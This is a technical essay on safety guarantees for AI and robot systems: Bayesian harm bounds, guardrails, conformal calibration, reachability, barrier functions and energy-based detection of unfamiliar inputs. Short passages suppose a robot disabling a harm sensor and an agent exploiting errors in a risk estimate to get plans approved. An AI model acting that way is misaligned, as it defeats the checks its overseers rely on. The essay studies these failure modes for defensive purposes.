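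We can get a stronger bound by first discarding implausible theories. We rank the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is below δ × prior(true), the true theory remains in this set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it remains, the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

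In the example, α has to be just below 0.001. Theories A and B stay, C drops out, and the bound falls from 0.25 to 0.001, which is low enough to allow the action. But if C's posterior were 0.002 instead, with B's slightly lower, C would stay and raise the bound to 0.5, so one improbable theory could block the action. Bengio and colleagues add that finding this set of theories is much harder than approximating the posterior.

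A lower δ makes the guarantee more reliable but the bound more cautious. With δ = 0.1, the bound can have up to a 10% chance of failing at some point, and the true risk could then be anything. With δ = 0.001, the weak bound would multiply every product by 100,000 instead of 1,000.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these ideas on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten random on/off features, and its average payout is the number of features that are on in both the arm and a hidden pattern. Individual payouts vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent can see the arms' features but has to infer the pattern from payouts, starting with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible patterns.

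The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set to about the average payout one can expect from the best arm. The agent prefers arms that pay well, so its goal conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 choices, and a guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion is above a limit. They ran 10,000 episodes and compared several guardrails:

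| Estimate that the guardrail uses | Result |
|---|---|
| True probability | Almost no explosions at low limits, many at a limit of 10% |
| Posterior average | No explosions at low limits, many at higher ones |
| Stronger bound, α near 0 | Few explosions but little reward, since it blocks almost everything |
| Stronger bound, α near 1 | Frequent explosions, since it blocks very little |

With intermediate values of α, the stronger bound performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The bound for independent data was about as conservative as the stronger bound with a low α, although its assumptions don't hold in this experiment.

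A limit of 10% per choice is unsafe even if the guardrail uses the true probabilities. If every choice carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 choices is 1 − 0.9^25 ≈ 93%. With a 1% limit, it could still reach 22%.

The researchers also checked how often the stronger bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm. With a prior of one in 1,024, a 90% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.0001. At larger values of α, the bound still held much more often than guaranteed, but this was because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, large values of α usually gave estimates that were too low. The overall record would therefore be a poor reason to relax the limit on α and trust the guardrail with more dangerous arms.

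### Comparing harm with and without an answer

The guardrail in Bengio's 2026 design doesn't search for a cautious theory. It asks the Predictor how likely harm is if the system releases an answer and how likely it is if the system withholds the answer. It then compares the log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

excess = logit Q(harm | c, release) − logit Q(harm | c, withhold)

Here c is the context in which the system is being used. The guardrail withholds the answer if the excess reaches a chosen threshold. The rule can lead to very different decisions from a 1% limit:

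| Harm if withheld | Harm if released | Excess | Threshold of 0.5 | Limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 2.30 | Withhold | Release |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Withhold | Release |
| 5% | 5.1% | 0.02 | Release | Withhold |
| 10% | 18.2% | 0.69 | Withhold | Withhold |

In the third row, the risk is about 5% either way, so withholding the answer would barely reduce it. In the first row, the answer makes harm ten times as likely, but harm remains very unlikely. The rule limits how much a single answer can multiply the odds of harm, but doesn't cap the probability itself.

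Subtracting one log-odds from the other also removes any error that shifts both by the same amount. It doesn't remove β, so the rule can't be applied to raw energies either. If releasing an answer narrows the energy gap between harm and no harm from 4 to 3, the excess equals β. With the values of β used above, a threshold of 0.8 would stop the answer when β is 1 or 2, but not when it is 0.5.

The guardrail relies on the posterior average, so it most resembles the second guardrail in the slot machine experiment. Its guarantee is also weaker than the 2024 bound in one respect, because Bengio and colleagues state their safety result relative to the posterior and treat whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards as a separate question. If the open gate has a risk of 0.2 under the posterior but a true risk of 0.4, the guardrail uses 0.2. They recommend a conservative threshold, but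 mainly to allow for errors in approximating the posterior.

The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option. This is reasonable for a chatbot asked about explosives, but not for a system that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis, and that a guardrail for an agent needs a cautious default action.

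Small increases can also add up. Suppose 100 answers each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.05. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would release all of them, but if their effects add up, they would raise the log-odds by 5 in total, taking a risk of 0.01% to about 1.5%. The paper therefore sets a second limit for the whole deployment, but it assumes that an ideal guardrail would stay within that limit. One suggestion is to give the system a risk budget that it uses up with each answer. This would require a rule for how the risks combine, which the paper leaves to future work.

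### If no theory is correct

The most serious objection to the 2024 bound is that the true theory may not be among those considered. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which this makes the posterior swing back and forth forever. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories are that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. Each toss multiplies the odds between them by 1.5, up or down. After 10,000 tosses, a typical surplus of 100 heads over tails would favour the 60% theory by about 4 × 10^17 to one. If tails is the harmful outcome, this theory puts the risk at 40%, as would the stronger bound for any ordinary α, although the true risk is 50%.

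They reply that with independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. This is somewhat reassuring if the closest theory is nearly right, but it doesn't restore the bound, because that theory can still underestimate harm.

Allowing any computer program as a theory, as the 2026 paper does, makes it more likely that the list includes the truth but lowers the prior of each theory. With a prior of 2^−L, a theory that takes 100 bits to describe, or about a dozen characters of text, has a prior factor of about 8 × 10^−31. For a 90% guarantee, α would have to be below 8 × 10^−32. Even an extremely improbable theory that predicts disaster could then stay in the set and block an action, which makes the bound less useful. Bengio and colleagues hope to find bounds that only need partial explanations, such as how one particular action could go wrong, so that no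 single theory would have to describe everything correctly.

### The unknown prior

Nobody can calculate δ × prior(true) without knowing which theory is true. In practice, one would have to guess a lower limit for the prior, for example by assuming that the true theory takes no more than a certain number of bits to describe. If the guess is too high, the guarantee fails without warning, and if it is too low, the system blocks safe actions.

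The 2024 paper doesn't solve this problem, and lists excessive caution first among its open questions. It suggests a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the system. This could rule out theories under which ordinary actions are dangerous, but would help less with actions no mentor has taken.

### What counts as harm

The methods in both papers need a definition of harm. In the 2024 paper, developers don't have to write a precise rule, but they need a source of data about harm, which the paper leaves to future work. The paper proposes that the system treat an instruction in ordinary language as having several possible meanings and keep a probability for each. A cautious theory could then include a cautious reading of the instruction.

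A system could also confuse harm with records of harm. Suppose a sensor reports whenever the robot hits someone. One theory predicts injuries and another predicts the sensor's reports, and both fit the data equally well while the sensor works. If the robot disables the sensor and then hits someone, the missing report counts as evidence for the second theory. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with a small enough α, both theories are very likely to remain in the set until the first failure. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt. This protection works only if the true theory stays in the set, so the unknown prior is a problem here too.

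In the 2026 paper, people define the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem alone, but they reply that theirs doesn't need to be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. This reply is good if the guardrail checks the Predictor's own answers, since nothing trains the Predictor to find gaps in the definition. It is less convincing if the guardrail checks plans from a separate agent that is trying to get them approved. The 2024 paper already raises the problem of how to stop such an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate, and the safety of agents built around the Predictor is outside the 2026 paper's scope.

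## Safety guarantees without a probability model

Bengio's bounds on harm need a prior, a posterior and a probability of harm under every theory. A model that outputs only energies provides none of these, but its users can still get guarantees by testing the energies on past cases and setting a cutoff, or by forbidding every action that might end badly under any disturbance in a chosen set.

### Setting a cutoff by rank

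Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, sets a cutoff from past cases. According to Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, it works with any score that is meant to be higher when the model's prediction fits the outcome badly. An energy is such a score, so the procedure is:

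1. Collect n cases that played no part in training, and compute the energy of what actually happened in each.
2. Sort these energies from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an error rate α. The cutoff is the energy at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In a new situation, predict the set of all outcomes with energies at or below the cutoff.

With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 5%, the cutoff is the 95th smallest energy, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. Suppose it is 3.1. For the cup from the earlier example, whose outcomes have energies of 1, 2 and 4, the predicted set contains "stays upright" and "tips over" but not "falls".

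If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the energy of its actual outcome is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking. The predicted set contains the outcome when that energy takes one of the first 95 places, which happens with probability 95%. This depends only on the order of the energies, so the inverse temperature β doesn't matter. For example, doubling every energy would double the cutoff and leave the set unchanged.

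Conformal prediction's guarantee doesn't depend on how good the energies are. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as making no assumptions about the model. The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random noise, but Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the prediction sets would then be useless.

A robot's safety filter needs a cutoff that rarely lets a hazardous action through. We can take 99 actions known to have been hazardous and rank them by the danger score the model gave each one. If the filter accepts only actions that score below the fifth smallest of these scores, it accepts a new hazardous action at most 5% of the time.

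The fraction of hazardous actions that a safety filter accepts is not enough to show that the probability of harm is below a 1% limit. Suppose the filter accepts 5% of hazardous actions and 80% of safe ones. If 1% of the proposed actions are hazardous, about 0.06% of the accepted ones are hazardous. If half of the proposed actions are hazardous, about 6% of the accepted ones are. So we also need to know the probability that the planner proposes a hazardous action.

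### Controlling an average loss

Some harms come in degrees. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any bounded loss that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. Suppose a robot carries plates, the loss is the share of them that break, and a setting λ makes the robot more careful. We choose the smallest λ for which:

n/(n + 1) × (average loss on the calibration cases) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

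Here B is the largest possible loss, and the second term assigns that loss to the new case. The expected loss in a new case is then at most α. With 99 cases, B = 1 and α = 5%, the calibration losses may add up to at most 4. If every loss is either 0 or 1, this allows four errors, and the cutoff is again the 95th smallest score.

In one application of this method, a program that marks polyps in medical images was allowed to miss 10% of a polyp's pixels on average. With 1,000 calibration images, it missed an average of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

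Using the method on a robot is harder, because we need to know the loss each calibration case would have had at every setting of λ. More caution can also increase the loss, for instance if a slow robot gets in people's way and they bump into it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, whatever α we chose. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that we can recover the guarantee if the procedure is stable, which roughly means that leaving out one calibration case changes little.

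### What the guarantee leaves out

An error rate of 5% is an average over cases. A filter could miss 1% of hazards in daylight and 21% at night and still meet a 5% target if 80% of the hazards occur in daylight.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, found that a safety filter can meet its overall target for missed hazards and still miss many hazards of one type. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a maze containing a block. The filter used the encodings of a world model taken from a paper on JEPAs that LeCun co-wrote, and applied the brakes whenever it refused an action. They calibrated it on 598 hazards to miss at most 2%. On new data, it missed 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those caused by the block, and it refused 30% of safe actions. A second filter with the same guarantee, but with an encoder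 trained only on safety labels, missed 2.9% of the block hazards and refused 16% of safe actions.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration cases. About one in 40 sets of 99 calibration cases would give a cutoff with a true error rate above 10%, and the user would not know.

Guaranteeing a very low error rate takes a lot of data. With 99 cases and a target error rate of 0.5%, the cutoff would be the 100th smallest score, which doesn't exist. The only valid cutoff is then infinite, so the predicted set contains every outcome, or the filter refuses every action. With n cases, a finite cutoff can't guarantee an error rate below 1/(n + 1), which is 1% here. Guaranteeing an error rate of one in a million takes at least 999,999 cases.

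The calibration cases for a safety filter must be hazards. To certify that a filter misses at most 0.1% of catastrophes, we would need records of 999 catastrophes. We could use simulated disasters or minor accidents instead, but the guarantee would then depend on how closely they resemble real catastrophes.

Every conformal guarantee above assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. More precisely, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A planner can easily break this assumption because it searches for unusual actions. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and left for future work the task of extending the bound to actions a planner proposes.

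*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where an agent changes its own behaviour. The method reweights data from an old policy known to be safe, using the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. If the new policy takes an action 30% of the time and the old one took it 10% of the time, that case counts three times. The method then limits this ratio so that the expected loss stays within the user's tolerance. This requires the probability of each action under both policies, which a planner that always takes the lowest-cost action doesn't supply unless someone adds randomness.

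### A test with a rice bottle

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests conformal calibration on a real robot arm. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a safety filter had to prevent spills. One world model used only a camera, and the other also used a touch sensor. In more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the camera-only model had put the probability of a spill below 20%.

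The researchers recorded 50 spills and chose cutoffs that should let through about 12% of them. The camera-only filter had to stop the arm whenever the predicted probability of a spill reached 2%, while the filter with touch had to stop it only at 24%. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, each filter allowed seven spills, or 14%. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the camera-only filter allowed 18% of pours and the filter with touch allowed 60%.

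The cutoffs thus made badly calibrated probabilities usable, because a cutoff uses them only as scores, as it would use energies. The camera-only model's poor predictions caused needless refusals instead of extra spills.

### Guardrails inside the planner

The second approach puts limits on what the system may do. In LeCun's 2026 lecture, a guardrail cost applies to every predicted step of a plan. His hierarchical planner, which breaks a trip to Paris into reaching the airport and then into smaller steps, has guardrails at each level. He describes the search for actions as "subject to safety guardrails", which in optimization usually means a hard constraint:

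minimize Σ_t C(s_t) subject to G(s_t) ≤ 0 for every t

The function G is positive if a state breaks the rule. A hard constraint differs from an added penalty. Suppose a short cut lowers a delivery robot's time penalty by 5 but adds a penalty of 3 for passing too close to a person. If the robot minimizes the total penalty, it takes the short cut. If keeping its distance is a hard constraint, it doesn't, however much time it would save.

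Either way, the planner checks predicted states. If the model predicts that the robot will pass a metre from someone and it actually passes at 20 centimetres, the robot breaks the rule even though its plan satisfied the constraint. With guardrails alone, safety therefore depends on the model's predictions being accurate and on G correctly identifying harmful states from their encodings.

### Reachability analysis

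Reachability analysis allows for errors by checking whether the system can avoid failure under every disturbance in a given set. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 metre to stop. On a slippery floor that reduces its braking to 1.5, it needs 1.33 metres. If the set includes that floor, a cautious filter must start braking at least 1.33 metres from the wall, however likely the floor is to be slippery. The guarantee doesn't cover disturbances outside the set. If spilled oil reduces the braking to 1, the robot needs 2 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall if it starts braking at 1.33.

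The general method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, computes a safety value V for each state. In discrete steps it is:

V(s) = min( l(s), max_a min_d V(s′) )

Here l(s) is the current distance from failure, which is negative once the system has failed, and s′ is the next state after action a and disturbance d. If V(s) is positive, the system can avoid failure whatever disturbances from the set occur.

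Solving this exactly means computing V for every state. With ten values per component, four components give 10,000 states. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies the method to world models whose encodings can have 544 components or more, so it has to approximate V, using a neural network trained on futures that the world model predicts. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) notes that safety filters of this kind rely on these predictions both in training and in use. If the model wrongly predicts that an action is harmless, the filter can learn the same mistake.

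*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) adds disturbances to the encodings themselves. The first test used a simple simulated car because its true worst case, which is unknown for most real systems, could be calculated for comparison.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function B is positive while the system is safe and limits how quickly the system may use up its safety margin. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) gives the condition for discrete steps, which we can write as:

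B(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − γ) B(s_t), with γ between 0 and 1

Let B be the distance between a robot's hand and a hot stove, and let γ = 0.2. If the hand is 10 centimetres away, it must be at least 8 centimetres away after one step and 6.4 after two, so it never touches the stove.

That holds only if the hand goes where the model predicts. Suppose each prediction can be off by up to 1 centimetre. From 1 centimetre away, the robot is allowed to plan a move to 0.8 centimetres, so the hand could hit the stove. We can prevent this by adding 1 centimetre to the required distance. But at 5 centimetres, the next predicted distance must then be at least 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5 centimetres, so the robot can't plan to get any closer. Allowing for a larger error restricts the robot further.

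This repair requires a known limit on the error. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026), which applies barrier functions to language models, acknowledges this and notes that its worst-case calculation can be too conservative. For world models, *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves that a barrier function in the space of encodings keeps the real system safe if the model's prediction error is small enough.

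An error limit measured on familiar data may not apply elsewhere. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) assumes that the largest possible error grows in proportion to the distance from the training data. If so, the safety margin has to grow as a plan moves away from that data. For noise with no upper limit, *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the probability that the system leaves the safe set within a given time, so this guarantee is probabilistic.

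### Combining the two approaches

Conformal prediction can supply the error limit that hard constraints need. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a JEPA world model. It measures prediction errors on held-out data, sets a conformal limit on them and works out how far the real system could drift from the plan. The possible states at each step form a "tube" around the plan, and the whole tube must satisfy the guardrail.

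For example, suppose each step adds an error of at most 1 centimetre and the controller corrects half of the existing deviation. The deviation can then never exceed 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 centimetres, so the plan must stay at least 2 centimetres from any obstacle.

They tested three simulated tasks, with 35 starting points and goals each. The table gives the share of trials in which the system kept to the constraint:

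| Method | Arm joint limit | Cube below 9 cm | Rope avoids obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Constraint without error margins | 100% | 25–31% | 69–78% |
| Learned reachability filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| Constraint with conformal tubes | 100% | 94% | 100% |

The method in the second row is close to the guardrail LeCun describes inside a JEPA's planner. It was enough for the arm but failed in most trials with the cube. Error margins made a large difference, though the researchers ran the competing methods themselves. Also, 35 trials without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of about 8%.

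The guarantee also needs a lot of data for long plans, because the allowed error rate must be divided among the steps. A 5% limit over 50 steps leaves 0.1% per step, which requires at least 999 calibration transitions. The guarantee also assumes that errors during planning resemble the calibration errors. Nath and colleagues support this assumption by collecting calibration data from varied starting points and goals and by keeping the tubes within a region of familiar encodings.

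*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) instead adjusts the error limit while the robot is running. After every step, the filter compares the predicted encoding with the one computed from the new observation. If the error exceeds the current limit too often, the limit rises. The filter then uses the lowest safety value among all encodings within that distance of the next prediction.

This relies on adaptive conformal inference, which doesn't require exchangeability. Whatever the data, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the limit differs from the target α by at most:

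(max(α, 1 − α) + η) / (ηT)

Here T is the number of steps and η controls how quickly the limit adapts. With α = 5% and η = 0.05, the difference is at most 20/T, or two percentage points after 1,000 steps. The full method also caps the error limit to exclude meaningless encodings, but choosing the cap again requires the exchangeability assumption.

Cao and Bansal tested the filter on a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone as in its training data. An existing filter measures uncertainty by how much several predictors disagree, but they all made the same wrong prediction and the car crashed. The new filter detected the errors and steered the car away. The car had to enter the slippery zone before the filter could detect them, so this approach only works if the first mistakes are survivable. The filter's guarantee is about how often predictions are wrong, and one wrong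 prediction can cause an accident.

### Where the probabilities go

These methods support LeCun's claim that the model itself doesn't have to be normalized. None of them needs the normalizing constant Z of the model's energies. But most of them still depend on probabilities somewhere else:

| Method | Assumption about model error | Where probability enters |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails in the planner | Predictions are accurate | Nowhere |
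| Reachability and barriers | Errors stay within a known set | Nowhere, if physics limits the errors |
| Conformal cutoff | New errors resemble old ones | The choice of calibration cases |
| Conformal tubes | New errors resemble old ones | The size of the disturbance set |

Physics sometimes limits how large a disturbance can be. A motor has a maximum force, for example, so we can bound the worst it can do without estimating how likely that is. A learned model's errors have no such limit, and a robot that had to guard against every conceivable error couldn't move. We therefore have to decide which errors are unlikely enough to ignore. Nath and colleagues make this decision explicitly by choosing an error rate, while someone who picks a disturbance set by intuition makes it without stating the probability.

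The factory with the closed gate is difficult for both approaches. Its records can't be used to calibrate a cutoff for an open gate. A worst-case planner would keep the gate closed if its designers had thought of the gate theory, and would open it if they hadn't. Successful tests with a dummy would lower the theory's posterior weight, but the worst-case planner would give the theory full weight until someone removed it from the set. Deciding when to remove it requires judging how probable it still is.

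## Energy-trained classifiers and the refusal of unfamiliar inputs

A system that has only seen the factory's gate closed should ideally detect when the gate is open and stop relying on its predictions. Energies seem well suited to this because their overall level, which normalizing discards, could show how familiar a situation is. Researchers have tested the idea mostly on image classifiers.

### The energy in a classifier

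For each image x, a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit and written f(x)[y] for class y. The Gibbs formula turns the logits into class probabilities, with −f(x)[y] as the energy of class y. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so ordinary training leaves the overall level of the logits undetermined. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, use this freedom to model the images as well as their labels. Their joint energy-based model, or JEM, defines the energy of an image as:

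E(x) = −ln Σ_y exp(f(x)[y])

The density of the image is then proportional to exp(−E(x)).

The energies of the cup's outcomes (1, 2 and 4) and the strange object's (11, 12 and 14) give the same probabilities. But if we treat these energies as negative logits, E(x) is 0.65 for the cup and 10.65 for the strange object, so the strange object's density is about 22,000 times lower than the cup's.

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) points out that ranking images by density doesn't require the normalizing constant Z, because Z is the same for every image. Z also cancels in the class probabilities.

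JEM's training objective has two parts:

ln p(x, y) = ln p(y|x) + ln p(x)

The first is the usual logarithmic score for the label. The second requires sampling, as in a Boltzmann machine. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a training image and its label.
2. Take an image from a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples or, 5% of the time, start from random noise.
3. Move this image down the slope of the energy in 20 steps, adding a little noise each time, and return it to the buffer.
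4. Adjust the network to make the correct label more probable, lower the energy of the training image and raise the energy of the sampled one.

Step 3 is a rough version of Langevin sampling. For the step size that Grathwohl and colleagues chose, the correct amount of noise would be about 140 times larger than the amount they used and would drown out the image. Their samples therefore don't follow the model's distribution, and the training only approximates maximum likelihood.

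### The original results

JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A standard network of the same type reached 95.8%, but removing batch normalization alone lowered its accuracy to 93.6%, which accounts for most of the gap. Earlier models that both classified and generated images had reached at most about 70%. Accuracy also depended on how the training objective was split, falling to 30% when the researchers trained JEM on the density of images within each class instead.

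On CIFAR-100, JEM was right 72.2% of the time and almost perfectly calibrated, as measured by expected calibration error. The same network without the energy term was more accurate, at 74.2%, but very overconfident.

JEM was also more robust than the ordinary network to adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image that lead the classifier to the wrong answer. Running a few sampling steps on the image before classifying it helped further because, as *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) explains, these steps tend to move any input towards images that are more probable under the model. At many attack strengths, though, JEM was still less robust than the best networks trained specifically against such attacks. The researchers could attack only 300 images because each attack took so much computation.

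They then tested whether JEM could recognize images unlike its training data. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random familiar image gets a more familiar-looking score than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are some of the results for models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles:

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Faces | Random noise |
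|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, energy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| JEM, highest class probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary classifier, highest class probability | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

JEM's class probabilities detected unfamiliar images better than its energy did, except when the images were random noise. The energy also depended on things other than familiarity. Of the images JEM generated, the 100 with the highest density were all cars, and within each class the highest-density images showed centred objects on white backgrounds. A cutoff on this energy might therefore refuse an ordinary photograph of a frog in a forest but accept one of a strange object on a white table.

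### Why calibration improved

These experiments don't show why calibration improved. The comparison with the ordinary network shows that adding the energy term helped, but this term trains the network on the density of images, exposes it to sampled images and discourages steep slopes that the sampler could follow to very low energies. Any of these effects could reduce overconfidence by keeping the logits from growing too far apart. A smoothness penalty without a density model might have worked equally well.

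In a further experiment, the researchers gave JEM labels for only 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and used the rest of the training set without labels. They report that this noticeably improved calibration but not accuracy. Unlabelled images can only affect the density term, so that term probably contributed to the better calibration, but the experiment still doesn't separate the effect of learning the density from the effect of smoothing the network.

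*Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) describes two versions of a JEM for text, one that computes the energy from the class logits and one that gives the energy a separate output. It suggests that the first could affect classification more, since the energy and the class probabilities are computed from the same logits.

### Instability and later versions

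Grathwohl and colleagues regularly had to restart training because their models diverged. They attributed this to occasional samples in the buffer with unusually high energy, which produced enormous updates to the network. They couldn't solve the problem by limiting the size of the updates without hurting performance. Training is also slow, because each sampling step takes about as much computation as a whole training step for an ordinary classifier.

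Several later papers try to fix these problems. *JEM++* (2021) keeps the objective but changes the training procedure to make it faster and more stable. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (Sustek, 2023) attributes an imbalance between the two halves of the energy update to poor samples, and proposes a way to rebalance the halves. It also adds a term that encourages more certain decisions, which could work against the calibration gain. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) relates JEM to adversarial training in order to better balance accuracy, robustness and image generation.

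A recent replication suggests the original method is still fragile. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models*, matched the original accuracy almost exactly, at 92.88%. But all four of his training runs collapsed after 115 to 132 passes through the data, short of the original 150, even though he used 40 sampling steps from the start, the setting that had stabilized the original model. Two runs used a different sampler, which showed no consistent advantage.

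JEM detected house numbers less well than first reported, with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.61 in the two runs with the original sampler. In one run, the AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.42 between passes 65 and 85, so the model went from rating house numbers slightly less familiar than CIFAR-10 images to rating them more familiar. Accuracy stayed at about 92% throughout, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the change. On four other sets of unfamiliar images, the AUROCs near the end of training were between 0.62 and 0.79.

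*Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that researchers have tested JEMs almost exclusively on images. This leaves little evidence about how JEMs would work for a robot's predictions.

### When to abstain

Refusing to answer has a cost too, such as a person's time. If a wrong answer costs L and abstaining costs c, a system that wants the lowest expected cost should abstain when:

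P(error|x) × L > c

Under what is often called Chow's rule, if a mistake is five times as bad as asking a person, the system should ask whenever the probability of a mistake is above 20%.

Like the 1% limit on harm, this rule requires a probability. The best answer for the cup, "stays upright", has a 29% chance of being wrong if β = 1 and 12% if β = 2, so the robot should ask in the first case and answer in the second. The probability must also be calibrated, because an overconfident system asks too rarely. Grathwohl and colleagues similarly say that a well-calibrated classifier can be more useful than a more accurate but poorly calibrated one, for instance when deciding whether to defer to a human.

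But calibration on familiar images doesn't guarantee good probabilities for unfamiliar ones. JEM's class probabilities were nearly perfectly calibrated on CIFAR-100, but those of a JEM trained on CIFAR-10 were worse than guessing at telling random noise from real photographs. If a classifier is trained only on animals and vehicles, any answer it gives for a house number will be wrong, even one with a probability of 99%. To apply the rule properly, we would have to include the chance that the image belongs to none of the classes. If that chance were 40%, the 99% answer would have about a 41% probability of error instead of 1%.

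### Refusing when the energy is high

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposes a simpler way to catch such images. The method computes E(x) from an ordinary classifier's logits and refuses any image whose energy is above a cutoff. In one example, the classifier gave its top class a probability of 1.00 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

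They set the cutoff so that the classifier accepted 95% of familiar images, much like a conformal cutoff. They then counted how many unfamiliar images it also accepted, averaged over six collections:

| Method | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 51% | 80% |
| Energy | 33% | 74% |
| Energy, after extra training | 3% | 48% |

The advantage of energy over class probability depends on the measure. For CIFAR-10, the average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell slightly for house numbers and textures.

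The extra training in the last row uses a large collection of other images as examples of unfamiliar inputs. It adds a penalty with two cutoffs, m_in and m_out:

average of max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + average of max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

The first term penalizes familiar images with energies above m_in, and the second penalizes unfamiliar ones with energies below m_out. LeCun and colleagues said face detection needs this kind of training. It works best if the new unfamiliar images resemble the unfamiliar ones used in training, and the CIFAR-100 classifier trained this way still accepted almost half of the new ones.

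Liu and colleagues also found that JEM's computationally demanding training wasn't necessary for detection. The energy of their ordinary classifier detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.67 for JEM's. Ordinary training can't ensure that energy tracks the density of the images, though they argue that the two are theoretically aligned because training lowers the energy of the correct class. Adding the same function of the image to every logit changes the energy without changing the class probabilities or the training loss. Two classifiers with identical probabilities could therefore rank images by energy in opposite orders. The energy's success at detection must be due to how networks happen to learn.

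*FEVER-OOD* (2024) examines weaknesses of this energy as a detector. One basic limitation is that a prediction favoring one class can have the same energy as a prediction favoring none. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one image logits of 2, 0 and 0, so the top class has a probability of 79%. It gives a second image three logits of 1.14, so each class has a probability of 33%. Both images have an energy of −2.24, so a cutoff on the energy would accept both or reject both.

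Energies also can't be carried over from one classifier to another. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detection methods on images of plant diseases, derives new cutoffs from the energies of its own classifier rather than reusing those from Liu and colleagues' extra training.

As with the safety filters discussed earlier, we can't infer how often an accepted image is unfamiliar just from the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts. We also need to know how common unfamiliar images are.

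### Unfamiliar images with high likelihoods

Normalized density models can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs, even though refusing any input with a low density seems a more principled solution. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, a normalizing flow that computes exact densities. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and measured its likelihoods in bits per colour value, where lower numbers mean higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits, while images of house numbers, a kind of image Glow had not been trained on, averaged 2.39. Over an image's 3,072 colour values, this difference makes the density about 10^994 times higher for the house numbers.

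The same problem also appeared with an autoregressive model and with variational autoencoders, and with other pairs of datasets. But it only happened in one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods than house numbers.

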